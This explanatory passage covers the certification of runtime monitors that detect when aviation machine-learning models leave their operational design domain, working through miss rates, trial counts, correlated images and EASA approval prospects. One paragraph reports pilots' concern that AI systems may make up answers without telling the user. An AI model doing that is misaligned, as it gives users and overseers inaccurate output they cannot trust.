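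The system should use an input only if the monitor approves it, and should treat a missing verdict as a rejection. A monitor that stops responding then makes the system less available but does not let bad inputs through. This does not protect against a monitor that gets stuck approving everything. To detect that fault, the software can regularly send the monitor a stored image that it should reject.

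The interval between such tests matters. If the monitor gets stuck once in 100,000 hours on average, and a test takes place every 1,000 hours, the monitor is out of action for

$$\frac{10^{-5}\times1{,}000}{2}=0.5\%$$

of the time. With a test before every two-hour flight, the figure falls to 0.001%.

### How many exits a monitor may miss

Take a system that leaves its ODD 0.01 times per flight hour, or once in 100 hours. After each exit, the model has a 50% chance of making a harmful error. The target is at most $10^{-5}$ harmful errors per hour, the limit for a major failure. If $m$ is the share of exits that the monitor misses, then

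$$0.01\times0.5\times m\le10^{-5},\qquad m\le0.2\%$$

The monitor may miss one exit in 500. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, it has to pass $n$ independent trials without a miss, where

$$(1-0.002)^n\le0.05,\qquad n\ge1{,}497$$

Stricter targets quickly put such a demonstration out of reach.

| Target per flight hour | Exits the monitor may miss | Trials without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
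| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 0.002% | about 150,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 0.00002% | about 15 million |

To be likely to pass even the test in the first row, a monitor must be much better than the requirement. One that misses 0.1% of exits, half the permitted share, has only a 22% chance of completing 1,497 trials without a miss. For an 80% chance, it must miss no more than about 0.015%. Testers can instead allow one miss, but then they need about 2,400 trials.

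The calculation also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to miss an exit when the model errs. This may be false, since an image with misleading detail can cause both to fail. In the worst case, every missed exit leads to a harmful error. The monitor must then miss no more than 0.1% of exits, and demonstrating this takes about 3,000 trials.

Other failures count against the same allowance. If the recovery function fails 0.1% of the times the system needs it, only 0.1% remains for missed exits. A monitor that is stuck 0.5% of the time exceeds the allowance, however accurate it is the rest of the time.

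Reducing the number of exits can be easier than improving the monitor. If a rule against flying in forecast fog cut exits to one in 1,000 hours, the monitor could be allowed to miss 2% of them, and 149 trials would be enough. The applicant would have to support the lower exit rate with evidence. The monitor's alarms cannot provide this evidence, because they leave out the exits that the monitor misses.

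The result covers only errors that occur after the system leaves its ODD. Errors on inputs inside the ODD need a separate allowance, and they were common in the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues.

### What counts as an independent trial

A trial is one exit from the ODD, not one image. At 15 images a second, 100 seconds in one fog bank produce 1,500 images, but these look so alike that they count as little more than one trial.

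Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials from the correlation $\rho$ between results within a group. For $n$ images in groups of $k$,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With 1,500 images, 100 per exit, and a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same exit, the effective sample size is about 30. Different approaches can also be correlated if they share an airport, a weather system or a camera. The testers should therefore vary all of these and measure how much the results still depend on them.

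The trials also have to include the right kinds of exit. Suppose 95% of exits in operation involve fog or glare, which the monitor always detects, and 5% involve smoke, which it never detects. It would pass any number of trials with fog and glare. In operation, the rate of harmful errors would be

$$0.01\times0.05\times0.5=2.5\times10^{-4}\ \text{per hour}$$

or 25 times the target. A kind of exit that the monitor cannot detect uses up the whole allowance even if it accounts for only one exit in 500. Adding trials of the known kinds does nothing to find it.

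Waiting for natural exits is slow, since at one exit per 100 flight hours, collecting 1,500 takes about 150,000 hours. Testers can cause some exits deliberately, as DLR did by flying too high and too fast. They can simulate others if they show that the monitor reacts to simulated images as it does to real ones. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* mentions a further option in Proposed Issue 03, "shadow operations", in which a system gathers experience in real operations. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would collect the 1,500 exits in about six months.

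Someone still has to find the exits that the monitor missed. At the permitted rate, there is one such miss in 50,000 flight hours, so inspecting a random sample of accepted images would be hopeless. An independent weather sensor or a second camera could help identify the flights worth examining. If an AI tool does the search, its errors also affect the result. EASA wants such tools qualified in proportion to the risk when people rely on their output without a full independent check.

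### Verifying a learned monitor

The usual software methods can show that a rule-based monitor applies its limits correctly, but they cover less of a monitor that learns what a normal input looks like. For example, they can show that the airborne program reproduces a trained autoencoder, but not that the autoencoder reconstructs images of fog badly. Even a monitor that simply counts edges depends on data, because engineers derive its threshold from training images. The program and the threshold therefore need separate evidence.

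The evidence for the threshold comes from exits that were not used to build the monitor. EASA expects training, validation and test data to be independent of one another, but may relax this for less critical uses. Paul and colleagues also separate the activities, so that the people who develop a network cannot tune it to the final test. For a learned monitor, the final test should also exclude images from the model's training set. Otherwise it may measure how well the monitor recognises images that were used to build both the model and the monitor.

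Formal verification can add proofs about small networks. The runway-alignment network was limited to 128 inputs and a few dozen internal units so that Marabou, a verification tool, could analyse it. Such a tool might prove that a monitor rejects every image within a set distance of a particular foggy one, but it cannot prove that images of real fog always fall within that distance.

A learned monitor also has its own ODD, and something has to check that its inputs stay within it. Designers can avoid an endless chain of monitors by allowing the learned monitor only to add rejections to those of a conventional one. Its misses then leave the conventional protection intact, and the safety assessment can take credit for the conventional monitor alone. The added false alarms still matter, especially in a system like the runway-alignment example, where losing all three outputs is catastrophic.

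### Whether monitoring only moves the burden

The main argument for monitoring is that a simple function can be easier to assure than a complex one. Checking whether a drone is above 50 m requires an altitude, a map and a comparison, while finding people from that height requires a neural network. Engineers can also improve the network without changing the height check. Monitoring can be one part of a larger assurance argument. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each meet only some certification objectives.

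The opposing argument is that the difficult evidence is still needed, but now for the monitor. The credit calculation supports this to some extent. Without a monitor, the model could make a harmful error on at most 0.1% of exits from the ODD, while a monitor may miss at most 0.2%, which is only half as strict. Monitoring therefore helps mainly where recognising an exit is much easier than performing the task outside the ODD.

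That is true of height, speed and missing data, but much less certain for unfamiliar images. In the runway experiment, the image monitor accepted about 81% of images with medium frosted blur, whereas the example allows it to miss 0.2% of exits. Paul and colleagues list the definition of an abnormal image as an open question, and without that definition nobody can write a requirement against which to verify the input filter. Their other open questions include how to estimate a model's failure probability and how to detect its failures at runtime.

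Pilots object to both kinds of monitoring error. In comments to Halldale, the European Cockpit Association warns that AI systems may stop answering at the limits of the ODD, or may make up an answer without telling the user. If a monitor rejects more inputs, the system makes up fewer answers but stops answering more often. The association also considers AI systems unsuitable for safety-related roles if nobody can understand how they make decisions.

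A more promising approach combines broader training of the model with a monitor. If the training reduced the chance of a harmful error after an exit from 50% to 5%, the monitor in the example could miss 2% of exits. The system would still need to leave the model's output unused outside the ODD, but a missed exit would less often be dangerous. The applicant would have to test the model and the monitor together on the same exits, because the benefit disappears if the monitor misses the very exits on which the model still fails.

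### Approvals by late 2026

According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. Its safety would be assessed continuously in service. EASA's overview for a conference of aviation authorities that September names no certified system and describes AI assistance to aircrew as an application still being explored. There is thus no confirmed approval whose input limits could serve as a precedent.

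The first approvals will probably concern Level 1 systems. Halldale quotes Andrew Mitchell of the pilot school FTE Jerez as saying that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that a person can override, before 2035. A certified traffic detector would leave decisions to the pilot, who could keep looking out of the window when the camera image became unusable. Its service record would therefore give only limited evidence about monitors for aircraft with no pilot to take over.
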